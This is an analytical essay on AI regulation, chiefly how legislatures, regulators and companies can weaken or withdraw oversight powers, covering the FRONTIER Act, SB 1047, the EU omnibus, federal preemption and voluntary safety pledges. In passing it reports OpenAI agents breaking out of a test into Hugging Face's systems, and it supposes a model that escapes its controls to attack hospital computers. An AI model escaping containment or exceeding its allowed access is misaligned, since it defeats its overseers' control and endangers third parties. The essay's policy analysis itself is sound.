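An official at a testing institute who needs a company's goodwill to see its next model has a reason to judge the current one leniently, which lowers q even if no politician intervenes. A legal right of access would remove much of this problem. The House draft of June 2026 would instead have required the largest developers to hire licensed auditors every six months, with full access to the developers' records, staff and systems. Auditors who want to keep a client might be lenient too, though a licensing body could punish them for it.

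Developers also know more about their models than officials do. The experts Wei interviewed complained that companies withheld information, citing OpenAI, which published less about GPT-4 than about earlier models. A former congressional staffer said that companies like to argue over technical details, and that officials feel they are losing these arguments even if they are right about the policy.

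*Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) found little sign that companies capture regulators through public comments alone. The study examined 2,664 comments that companies, universities, campaign groups and others sent to US agencies in 40 consultations on AI. For comments of the same length, universities, governments and civil society groups cited significantly more research and legal sources than businesses did. The researchers could not observe private meetings, which the experts in the earlier study considered far more important than flooding officials with documents.

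A regulator also depends on AI companies as possible future employers of its staff. One of Wei's interviewees expected companies to compete to hire the officials who wrote the first AI rules, because they would have the contacts and know how to interpret the text. Other interviewees did not yet see this as a serious problem. A statute that requires companies to open their models to inspectors can't easily stop those inspectors from hoping for jobs at the companies.

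### Removing a regulator from a draft

A company that gets a bill changed before it passes may never need to ask the legislature to take powers back. California's SB 1047, a 2024 bill on catastrophic risks from AI, is a clear example. The original text would have created a new state body, the Frontier Model Division, to oversee the largest models, and let the attorney general sue a developer for negligent safety practices before any harm occurred.

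In July 2024 Anthropic asked Wiener to remove the division and sharply narrow enforcement before harm occurred. It argued that safety practices were still too new for the state to prescribe in detail. In August a committee cut the division from the bill and limited most enforcement before harm occurred to court orders. Wiener said the amendments addressed the core concerns of Anthropic and others in the industry. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September, after OpenAI, Meta and many others had opposed it.

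Few other cases include a public request, a matching change and a legislator who linked the two. An expert on European policy told Wei that companies had tried to widen the EU AI Act's exemption for open-source models and to raise the Act's computing threshold so that fewer models would count as advanced. Others described how Cédric O, a former French minister for digital affairs, co-founded the French developer Mistral and then lobbied on the Act. The final Act gave open-source developers some relief, but France and other governments also wanted this, so Mistral may have made little difference.

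### The EU's postponement of high-risk duties

The omnibus that took effect in July 2026 postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess credit. For most of these systems, the start date moved from August 2026 to December 2027. For AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover, such as medical devices, it moved from August 2027 to August 2028.

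Companies had asked for more. In July 2025 more than 40 European firms, including Airbus, ASML and Mistral, asked for a two-year pause covering both high-risk systems and general-purpose models. CCIA, whose members include American technology companies, also called for a pause. A Commission spokesman ruled out a pause the next day, and the duties for general-purpose models began on schedule that August. By November, when it proposed the omnibus, the Commission had changed its position on high-risk systems.

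It had a practical reason to do so. The Act relies on technical standards to explain how a company can meet the high-risk duties. The European standards bodies were due to finish those standards in 2025 but were far behind. Many member states had also missed the deadline for naming their regulators. Sweden's prime minister had called for a pause in June 2025, and in September Mario Draghi, a former head of the European Central Bank, called for a pause on the high-risk rules.

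The missing standards could probably have led to some delay without any lobbying. They don't explain why the omnibus also narrowed the definition of a "safety component", since late standards are a reason to wait, not to cover fewer systems. Businesses had long complained about overlapping rules, and the Commission was already simplifying laws in many fields, so lobbying may have contributed more to this change than to the delay. One of Wei's interviewees suspected in 2024 that companies might be deliberately slowing the standards work. If that suspicion is right, the missing standards also partly reflect the companies' influence.

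Birhane and colleagues cite reports that the Commission adopted the industry's call for simplification "uncritically", but that is hard to reconcile with the omnibus itself. Developers of general-purpose models did not get their pause, and the Commission's enforcement powers over them began in August 2026 as planned. The omnibus also gave the AI Office more systems to supervise. If frontier developers were trying to weaken their EU regulator, they mostly failed.

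The delay may still have damaged the Act's credibility. The omnibus took effect only days before the August 2026 deadline, so companies that had spent money to be ready in time gained little, while those that had risked waiting for a delay saved the expense. This may make companies less willing to spend money preparing for the December 2027 deadline.

### Overriding state laws in the United States

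American states have passed most of the country's AI rules, so companies that want lighter regulation have tried to get Congress to preempt them. Through preemption, Congress can take away powers that a state legislature gave its regulator. California, for example, could lose the power to enforce its AI law even if the state never repealed it.

In 2025 the House passed a ten-year moratorium on enforcing state AI laws as part of a large tax and spending bill. Ted Cruz, who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, championed it, arguing that the country needed to free its AI industry to compete with China. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium from the bill. House Republicans considered adding another version to the annual defence bill, but Fox News' *State-level AI rules survive — for now — as Senate sinks moratorium* reports that they dropped the idea in December after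 Republican senators, including Josh Hawley, objected.

President Trump then tried to limit state AI laws without Congress. In December 2025 he ordered the Justice Department to challenge them in court and made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some broadband funding. An executive order can't repeal a state law, but a lawsuit may pressure a state into changing one. In May 2026, while Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department were suing over Colorado's 2024 AI Act, the state replaced it with a weaker law. No court had ruled by then, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). The lawsuits may have made the legislature act sooner, but Colorado had already postponed the Act in 2025, and its governor had wanted changes since signing it in 2024.

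The next attempt in Congress to limit state AI laws offered the states' defenders federal safety rules in return. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank, had summed up the main objection to the moratorium as "you can't preempt something with nothing", as quoted in Roll Call's *What to watch from Trump's national AI standard* (2026). On 4 June 2026 Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act. It would have barred states for three years from regulating how companies build AI models, but let them keep regulating how people use AI. Large developers would have had to publish safety plans and undergo audits, with penalties of up to $1 million a day.

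The preemption and the main federal duties would have expired together after three years unless Congress renewed them, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). A developer planning four years ahead might therefore have faced no federal duty by the time its model was ready, although states could have started regulating again.

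DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) concluded that the draft could displace the three state laws on frontier developers, in California, New York and Illinois. The sponsors later split the draft into separate bills. The FRONTIER Act, which they introduced on 23 July, carries the draft's safety provisions and is narrower. It covers only developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations. It would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting.

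Trahan changed course on 19 November, about two weeks after her party won the House. Her new summary of the bill calls for "floor preemption", which would let states keep any law that protects people more than the federal one. She has not released the full text. At a panel on 1 December, Fiefia was still criticising the bill's three-year preemption, saying "Three years is a lifetime in AI" (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*).

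The industry's wish for preemption is well documented. In Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Debate In Congress's Hands* (2026), policy analysts said that major technology companies were increasingly lobbying for it. But none of this shows that lobbying produced a particular clause in the House draft. The super PAC Leading the Future backed Obernolte in his primary on 2 June, two days before he released the draft. Fox News' *Trump-backed candidates score major boost from deep-pocketed AI Super PAC* (2026) quotes the group praising its "proven legislative champions". The group was probably supporting a view he already held, since he had led the House's work on AI before it existed.

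Trahan's change also does not prove that the election frightened her. Unions and safety groups had attacked the preemption clause since June, and a Democratic majority would have improved her bargaining position even if voters had ignored AI. Preemption has repeatedly failed despite the industry's money. CCIA also lost in Connecticut, where the governor signed a broad AI law in May 2026 after the group asked him to veto it.

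### A strong regulator or a single weaker one

Some developers have asked for regulation. Anthropic endorsed California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026 and requires large frontier developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. In September 2026, OpenAI called for mandatory national safety rules (Reuters, *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules*). Anthropic has also drafted its own bill. Sam Liccardo, a Democrat who represents much of Silicon Valley, says that large developers and safety advocates both support disclosure, transparency and outside audits (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

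OpenAI called for national rules less than two months after its agents broke out of a test and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The company may have concluded that it needed rules, or that rules were coming and it should help write them. Its call is also compatible with the aims of Leading the Future, the fund that OpenAI's president helped pay for, which wants a national framework too. OpenAI and the fund could still disagree about how strict the framework should be.

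Experts have offered conflicting explanations for why a company would support regulation. One of Wei's interviewees thought some companies sincerely put public safety first. A former congressional staffer thought large companies wanted the law to require what they already did, so that competitors would have to match it and the large companies would face no extra cost. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) warns that lawmakers turn for advice to dominant companies with their own interests in the result. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) also fears capture of a central AI regulator, but says technology companies have rarely lobbied for rules that keep out competitors. It also expects pressure from many other groups, such as lawyers, teachers and media companies whose work AI threatens.

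A company that mainly wants strong safety rules has little reason to oppose floor preemption, which lets states such as California go further than Congress. A company's position is therefore useful evidence of its motives, but opposition doesn't prove bad faith. Matt Schruers, who heads CCIA, points to state laws that require companies to verify users' ages while restricting the personal data they could use to do it. A company could want a strict national rule and still object to having to comply with 50 different state rules.

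A company's commitment to regulation faces a harder test when the regulator's powers could block its releases. Large developers already accept some form of disclosure and audits, but these alone would not stop a dangerous model. Support for an enforceable power to halt models would be stronger evidence, especially if the company kept supporting it after the regulator had halted one of its own. No developer has had a model halted by a dedicated AI regulator in Britain or the United States.

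A company that asks for a single national regulator, even sincerely, is asking for something easier to withdraw than several state regulators. Suppose three states each have a 20 per cent chance of repealing their frontier AI laws within four years. If those chances are independent, the chance that all three laws are repealed is 0.2³, or 0.8 per cent. A single federal law with the same 20 per cent chance of repeal is 25 times as likely to leave the country without a frontier AI law. In practice the chances are not independent, because the same companies lobby in every state and Congress can preempt all three laws at once. A federal law that sets a minimum standard would reduce the risk more than one that sets a maximum, because stricter state laws would still be in force if Congress repealed it.

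### Promises that companies can revoke

Companies also make safety promises that no law requires, and these are easier to withdraw than a regulator's powers. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, committed the company to pause development if its safeguards did not keep up with its models' abilities. Version 3.0 took effect on 24 February 2026 and dropped that pledge. Transformer explained in *The end of voluntary pauses* (2026) that under the new policy Anthropic would not pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (2026) lists a further revision three months later.

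Anthropic faced the same time inconsistency as the government in Kydland and Prescott's flood plain example. The pledge was easy to make in 2023, when a pause was a distant possibility. By 2026, keeping it might have meant pausing while competitors continued. Anthropic could change the policy without anyone else's consent.

The White House accord of September 2026 has more signatories but little more legal force. OpenAI, Anthropic, Nvidia, xAI, Google and Meta promised internal controls, board oversight and outside audits, and Trump called the pact "morally binding". If one company left, the others would have a reason to reconsider, because they would still be paying for audits while a competitor was not.

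| Promise | Who can revoke it | Legal consequence of breaking it |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's own safety policy | Anthropic | None from the policy itself |
| White House accord | Any company, for its own part | None from the accord itself |
| Duties under California's SB 53 | California's legislature and governor, or Congress by preemption | Penalties of up to $1 million per violation |

California's law gives voluntary promises some legal force. A large developer must follow the safety framework it has published, and the attorney general can sue if it doesn't. But the company writes the framework and may change it, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. A developer could therefore legally drop a pledge to pause, but it would have to do so publicly rather than quietly ignore the pledge.

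Voluntary promises may also delay legislation, because a legislator can point to the accord as a reason to wait. Several of the experts Wei interviewed thought companies used their own safety policies to shape what regulators would later require. Nobody has shown that the accord has delayed a bill, and the sponsors of the FRONTIER Act have continued to work on theirs. If Congress did wait and a company then abandoned its promises, which it could do in a day, legislators would need months to pass the law they had put off.

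## Provisions that make withdrawal harder, and what current AI proposals contain

A legislature can make a regulator's powers harder to take back, for example by giving the regulator a separate income or letting other people enforce the law. If these protections are in an ordinary statute, a later legislature can repeal them along with the powers. The protections can still raise K, the legislature's loss from withdrawing a power, because politicians then have to act more openly, take longer or anger more people.

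### Levies, fixed terms and automatic duties

An industry levy protects a regulator against a quiet budget cut only if the regulator can spend the money without the legislature's yearly approval. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission recovers most of its costs from the companies it licenses, but Congress still sets its budget every year. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau needs no yearly vote, but Congress can still cut its funding by changing the law. In July 2025 Congress almost halved the maximum the bureau could draw from the Federal Reserve, in the same tax and spending law that had nearly included the moratorium on state AI laws.

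A levy is safer if the companies paying it need the regulator to function. Since 1992, American drug companies have paid fees that help the Food and Drug Administration hire reviewers. They cannot sell a new drug until the agency approves it, so they would suffer if it ran out of money. An AI developer that is allowed to release a model unless the regulator objects would benefit if the regulator lacked the money to object.

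Fixed, staggered terms stop a new government from replacing all of a regulator's leaders at once. If five members serve five-year terms and one term ends each year, the government needs about three years to appoint a majority. It could get one sooner by passing an Act that adds seats, or by closing the regulator and opening another, as Hungary did with its data protection office. In the US, staggered terms now offer little protection because the president can probably dismiss most commissioners at will. In Britain, they could still restrain a minister if the Act that set up the regulator also limited dismissal and barred second terms.

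If duties apply automatically above a threshold, officials cannot spare a company by never naming it. Under the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill, any company that trains a model above a computing threshold would become a frontier developer without officials having to designate it. Officials could still weaken the duties by raising the threshold. The bill would let a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security raise it by regulation, but not lower it. An increase would take at least 180 days to apply and would not excuse earlier breaches, so a developer could not count on it to escape a penalty.

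One of the bill's main duties, that the largest developers hire a licensed outside evaluator, would begin only a year after the Under Secretary first licensed one that could take on the work. The Under Secretary could postpone the duty indefinitely by licensing nobody, unless a court intervened.

### Lawsuits, outside auditors and overlapping laws

A legislature can also let others enforce the law, in case the regulator loses the will or the money to do it. The FRONTIER Act would allow state attorneys general to seek penalties of up to $1 million a day for breaches of its transparency, reporting and evaluation duties. California could then sue a developer even if the president had told federal officials to leave the company alone.

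The federal attorney general could halt the state's case, however, by suing over the same breaches. The state's case would resume only if the federal one ended without a binding decision on the merits. An attorney general friendly to the company might agree to a small penalty, which would also end the state's case if a court made the agreement a binding judgment.

The bill gives the public no right to sue a developer. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes two other bills, one from Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy and one from Trahan, that would create new grounds for suing over hacking by AI agents. People who have been harmed have a reason to sue no matter which party is in power. But Congress can also remove the right to sue. In 2005, after cities and victims had sued gun makers over shootings, it barred most such lawsuits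 and told courts to dismiss those already under way.

Outside auditors could keep examining models if Congress closed the government's testing institute. Under the FRONTIER Act, an evaluator would send each report to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time, and the developer would have to publish a version within 30 days. Officials would then find it harder to claim they had not known of a danger. An evaluator that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to refer it to the commerce secretary within 72 hours, but the bill does not require the secretary to reply or to explain a decision to do nothing.

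The Under Secretary could weaken this system by licensing lenient evaluators. The bill seems written with this problem in mind, because it would require the Government Accountability Office, which works for Congress, to report every year on whether evaluators are independent of the industry.

Overlapping state, national and international powers protect against repeal at one level, as long as the national law leaves the others in place. The FRONTIER Act as introduced would block only "new" state obligations, but according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), the clause is aimed at the existing laws in California, New York and Illinois. It would also stop a state from requiring a safety approval before release, though it does not clearly rule out a state power to halt a model in an emergency.

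If Congress later repealed the federal duties but kept this clause's limits on state law, neither the federal government nor the states would regulate transparency, auditing or incident reporting. Drafters could prevent this by adding a sentence that ends those limits whenever the federal duties end. Congress cannot change the EU's powers over the same models, but the EU's AI Office can restrict a model only within the EU.

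### Published reasons and expiry dates

If officials must publish their reasons before suspending a power, they will find it harder to suspend it as a favour to a company. US courts already require agencies to justify dropping a rule. In 1981 the Reagan administration cancelled a rule that would have required airbags or automatic seat belts in new cars. The Supreme Court held in 1983 that officials had not adequately justified the decision, and the government issued a new version of the rule the next year. The FRONTIER Act would require the secretary to give written reasons for lifting a halt early, and to explain to Congress why a halt was allowed to expire. Such duties restrain only officials, because a legislature does not have to give reasons for repealing a law.

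An expiry date with a compulsory review protects against outdated rules and against a captured regulator that would otherwise go unreformed. It can also end a power that almost everyone wants to keep. In July 2023 the US House voted 409 to 1 to extend a programme protecting chemical plants from terrorists, but one senator, Rand Paul, blocked quick passage in the Senate, and the programme expired days later. The government lost its authority to inspect the plants, and Congress had not restored it two years later.

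Britain managed this better with a 2014 surveillance law, which required an independent review before the law expired at the end of 2016. The review came out in 2015, and Parliament passed a replacement a month before the deadline. But ministers wanted to keep the surveillance powers and controlled the parliamentary timetable. Ministers who had turned against an AI regulator could let its powers expire whatever the review concluded. It would be safer to require the review but let the powers continue unless Parliament voted to end them.

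### The FRONTIER Act's emergency orders

The FRONTIER Act would let the secretary of commerce suspend or restrict a model's development, release or internal use after finding an imminent catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk is, roughly, a risk that the model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. A provisional order would need only a preliminary judgment and would last up to 45 days. A final order would last 90 days, and the secretary could renew it only with a new finding.

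The president can dismiss the secretary at any time, so the president would effectively control the power. The Under Secretary would write most of the rules, but the secretary would fill that post without Senate confirmation, so the new Democratic Senate majority could not block a weak candidate. The secretary would have to consult the Under Secretary about a halt but could ignore the advice.

The new office would also start without dedicated funding. *the frontier act barely creates its implementing office*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, points out that the bill creates the Under Secretary in a single line of its definitions and authorises no money. The June draft had authorised $100 million a year for three years. Congress would still have had to appropriate that money, but supporters could have pressed it to meet the figure. The bill lets the Under Secretary charge developers fees,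 but only to cover the cost of registering them. An office that must write five or six sets of rules and procedures in 180 days could easily fail for lack of staff, without anyone voting to weaken it.

The bill would also protect developers by making these orders the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. A president might get round this by giving another reason, such as export control. The bill also says that no other law may authorise such action unless it refers to this section, but a later Congress could override that rule, as a later Parliament could in Britain.

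The House referred the bill to two committees on 23 July, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). If it does not pass before the current Congress ends in early January, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Trahan may go ahead without Obernolte, who had not accepted her changes by the end of November. Her version would leave stricter state laws in force, widen incident reporting, and require disclosure and audits when AI systems help build new models, according to a Politico report that Lau and colleagues summarise. Lau and colleagues mention no change to the emergency orders or to the office's funding. The bill introduced in July has no expiry date, unlike the June draft.

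### Anthropic's draft and the need for a judge

Under Anthropic's draft bill, only the Commerce Department could ask for a model to be halted, and a federal judge in Washington would decide. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, an October Reuters story based on Politico's reporting, gives the same thresholds of 50 casualties and $1 billion. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's control. The FRONTIER Act covers more risks, including chemical and nuclear weapons.

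Federal judges serve for life, and Congress can remove them only by impeachment. A judge could therefore order a halt that the president disliked, or refuse one that he wanted for political reasons. But a judge could not act until the commerce secretary brought a case, and the president can dismiss the secretary. So the draft would do more to reassure developers that the government will not abuse the power than to convince them it will use it.

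Anthropic has reason to worry about abuse, because in June 2026 the government forced it to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks, four months after banning the company from the Pentagon. Anthropic's draft would bar every other federal department and official from suspending a model.

Anthropic's draft would let developers pay the evaluators who examine their models, provided the payment did not depend on the result. It would also override some state laws, including California's. Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic proposes federal AI safety law to Congress* describes this as contradicting the company's statement in June that states should keep full authority "absent a strong federal law". The two positions are consistent if Anthropic considers its own draft strong. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, called the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the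 FRONTIER Act.

### A pause that ends when an agency exists

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 23 September. It would permanently ban superintelligence and pause work on the most advanced systems until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had set safety rules, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). After that, developers would need federal approval to deploy such systems. The Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency* reports that people who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years and companies would face a "corporate death penalty".

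A developer benefits under the FRONTIER Act if officials do nothing, but inaction under this bill would keep every advanced developer waiting. A president who wanted faster AI progress therefore could not help the industry by leaving the department unstaffed, and developers would have a reason to lobby for its budget, as drug companies have for the agency that approves their drugs.

The president could instead set up a small department, have it issue a few weak rules and declare the pause over. In a one-page summary from early September, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar wrote that the pause would last until the new body was "up and running" and had "clear rules and model review processes". If the president could decide when these conditions were met, the pause might be short. A court could apply them more strictly, but only if the law gave someone the right to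 sue.

The effect of abolishing the department later would depend on how Congress had worded the pause.

| Wording of the law | What happens if Congress abolishes the department |
|---|---|
| The pause lasts until the department has issued its rules | The pause has already ended and does not return |
| The pause applies whenever no department is operating | The pause returns at once |
| Nobody may deploy an advanced model without the department's approval | Nobody can grant approval, so new deployments stop unless Congress repeals this requirement too |
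| Another body takes over if the department closes | That body grants or refuses approval |

The sponsors' summaries use the word "until", and on that wording alone, abolishing the department would leave developers free to train new models. They might still be unable to deploy those models if Congress had left the approval requirement in force. The ban on superintelligence would also survive, and prosecutors could enforce it without the department, but nobody would be monitoring models for violations.

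A pause that returned automatically if the department closed would protect the department from developers, because closing it would stop their work. To free developers, Congress would have to repeal the pause openly. But the same provision would give the industry's fiercest opponents a reason to attack the department. If they lacked the votes for a permanent ban, they could get something close to one by refusing to fund the department.

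The pause has another weakness that no wording can fix. It would affect all the leading developers from its first day, whereas most developers might never receive an emergency order under the FRONTIER Act. The leading developers would therefore have a common reason to seek repeal before the department had made any decisions or won any supporters.

In March Sanders had proposed a different way to end a pause on building AI data centres. Under the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), construction could resume only after Congress passed a law to protect the public from AI. That law would have to lift the pause explicitly, according to WIBC's *Sanders and AOC Propose Nationwide AI Data Center Freeze*. A president could not end this pause by creating a weak agency, and closing an agency would not affect it, but Congress could still end it by passing a weak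 law.

### A licensing board for Britain

*A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*, a British proposal from the campaign group ControlAI, also relies on advance permission. It would turn the AI Security Institute into a statutory regulator. A company would need a licence to train a model above a computing threshold of 10²⁵ operations, and large data centres would need one too. An AI Security Board would set the thresholds and could order a company to shut down a model.

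ControlAI calls the regulator independent but does not explain how it would raise money or who could dismiss its board. Its plan would also have placed the regulator under the science and technology department, which Burnham has since abolished. If Parliament adopted the plan without settling these points, ministers would probably appoint the board and set the regulator's budget, as they do for many British regulators. They could then weaken the regulator without changing the Act, by appointing board members who favoured higher thresholds.

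If ministers left the board without enough members to act, the law would still forbid unlicensed training. Developers would be unable to get new licences, so they would press ministers to fill the seats, though they might prefer members friendly to them.

| | FRONTIER Act, as introduced | Anthropic's draft | Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | ControlAI's proposal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who can halt a model | The commerce secretary | A federal judge, at the Commerce Department's request | The new department, by refusing approval | The AI Security Board |
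| Who can dismiss that person | The president | Congress, by impeaching the judge; the president can dismiss the secretary | The president, if one secretary leads the department | Not specified |
| Who can withdraw the power | Congress and the president, or two-thirds of both chambers | The same | The same | Parliament |
| Funding | No new money; fees cover registration only | Developers may pay evaluators; press accounts mention no other funding | Not specified in the sponsors' summaries | Not specified |
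| State law | Blocks new duties in three areas; the reworked version would spare stricter state laws | Overrides some laws, including California's | Not mentioned in the sponsors' summaries | Britain has no state laws |

### A halted developer asks for repeal

Suppose the FRONTIER Act is in force and an evaluator finds that a leading developer's newest model can escape its controls and attack hospital computers. The commerce secretary serves a provisional order, and the developer must withdraw the model but has ten days to ask for a hearing. The secretary then has 30 days to decide. Until there is a final order, the developer cannot ask a court to review the evidence, but it can argue that the law is unconstitutional.

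The developer starts lobbying Congress to repeal the power. A repeal would probably take months, and the president might veto it. Lobbying the president would be quicker, because the halt ends by day 45 if the secretary signs nothing more.

The bill would make that lapse hard to reverse. The secretary may not issue a second provisional order against the same activity unless the facts have materially changed, and can issue a final order only while a provisional one is in effect. A stricter secretary who took office the next month could not restart the halt just because they disagreed with the decision to let it lapse. New test results might count as changed facts, but the developer could dispute that.

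If the secretary resists the lobbying and signs a final order on day 44, the order lasts until day 134. Keeping the model off the market for a full year would take that order and three renewals. If the secretary has a 90 per cent chance of signing each time, the halt has about a 66 per cent chance (0.9⁴) of lasting the year. The short expiry dates protect the developer from a halt that lasts longer than the danger, but they also give the developer four opportunities to lobby the secretary.

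Defying the order could cost the developer $10 million a day. If the model earned $30 million a day, the developer could pay that and still make money. The threat of up to ten years in prison for wilful violations would probably deter it more. But only the federal government could enforce the order, so the developer would have less to fear if the president supported it. State attorneys general could not intervene, because their right to sue under the bill does not cover emergency orders.

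Under Anthropic's draft, the same finding reaches the Commerce Department within 72 hours. The developer's best chance is to persuade the department not to go to court. If the developer fails and the judge orders a halt, lobbying becomes harder because the judge could refuse a request from the secretary to lift the order. Press accounts do not give a time limit for these orders. If there is none, the halt continues until someone persuades the judge to end it, whereas under the FRONTIER Act it ends unless the secretary acts.

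Congress could still free the developer from the judge's order. In 1852 the Supreme Court ruled that a bridge at Wheeling obstructed boats on the Ohio River and ordered its owners to raise or remove it. Congress declared the bridge lawful the same year, and the Court later accepted that its order no longer applied. The developer could ask Congress for a similar law allowing it to release its model. If the president supported it, a bill for one company might attract less opposition than a bill repealing the whole power.

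Under either design, full repeal would also put the developer at a disadvantage by removing the rule that no other federal official may suspend a model for the same reason. A later president could then try to stop the company's models without a written finding or a judge. The developer might do better to keep the law and ask Congress to raise the damage threshold from $1 billion to $100 billion, a change that few voters would notice.
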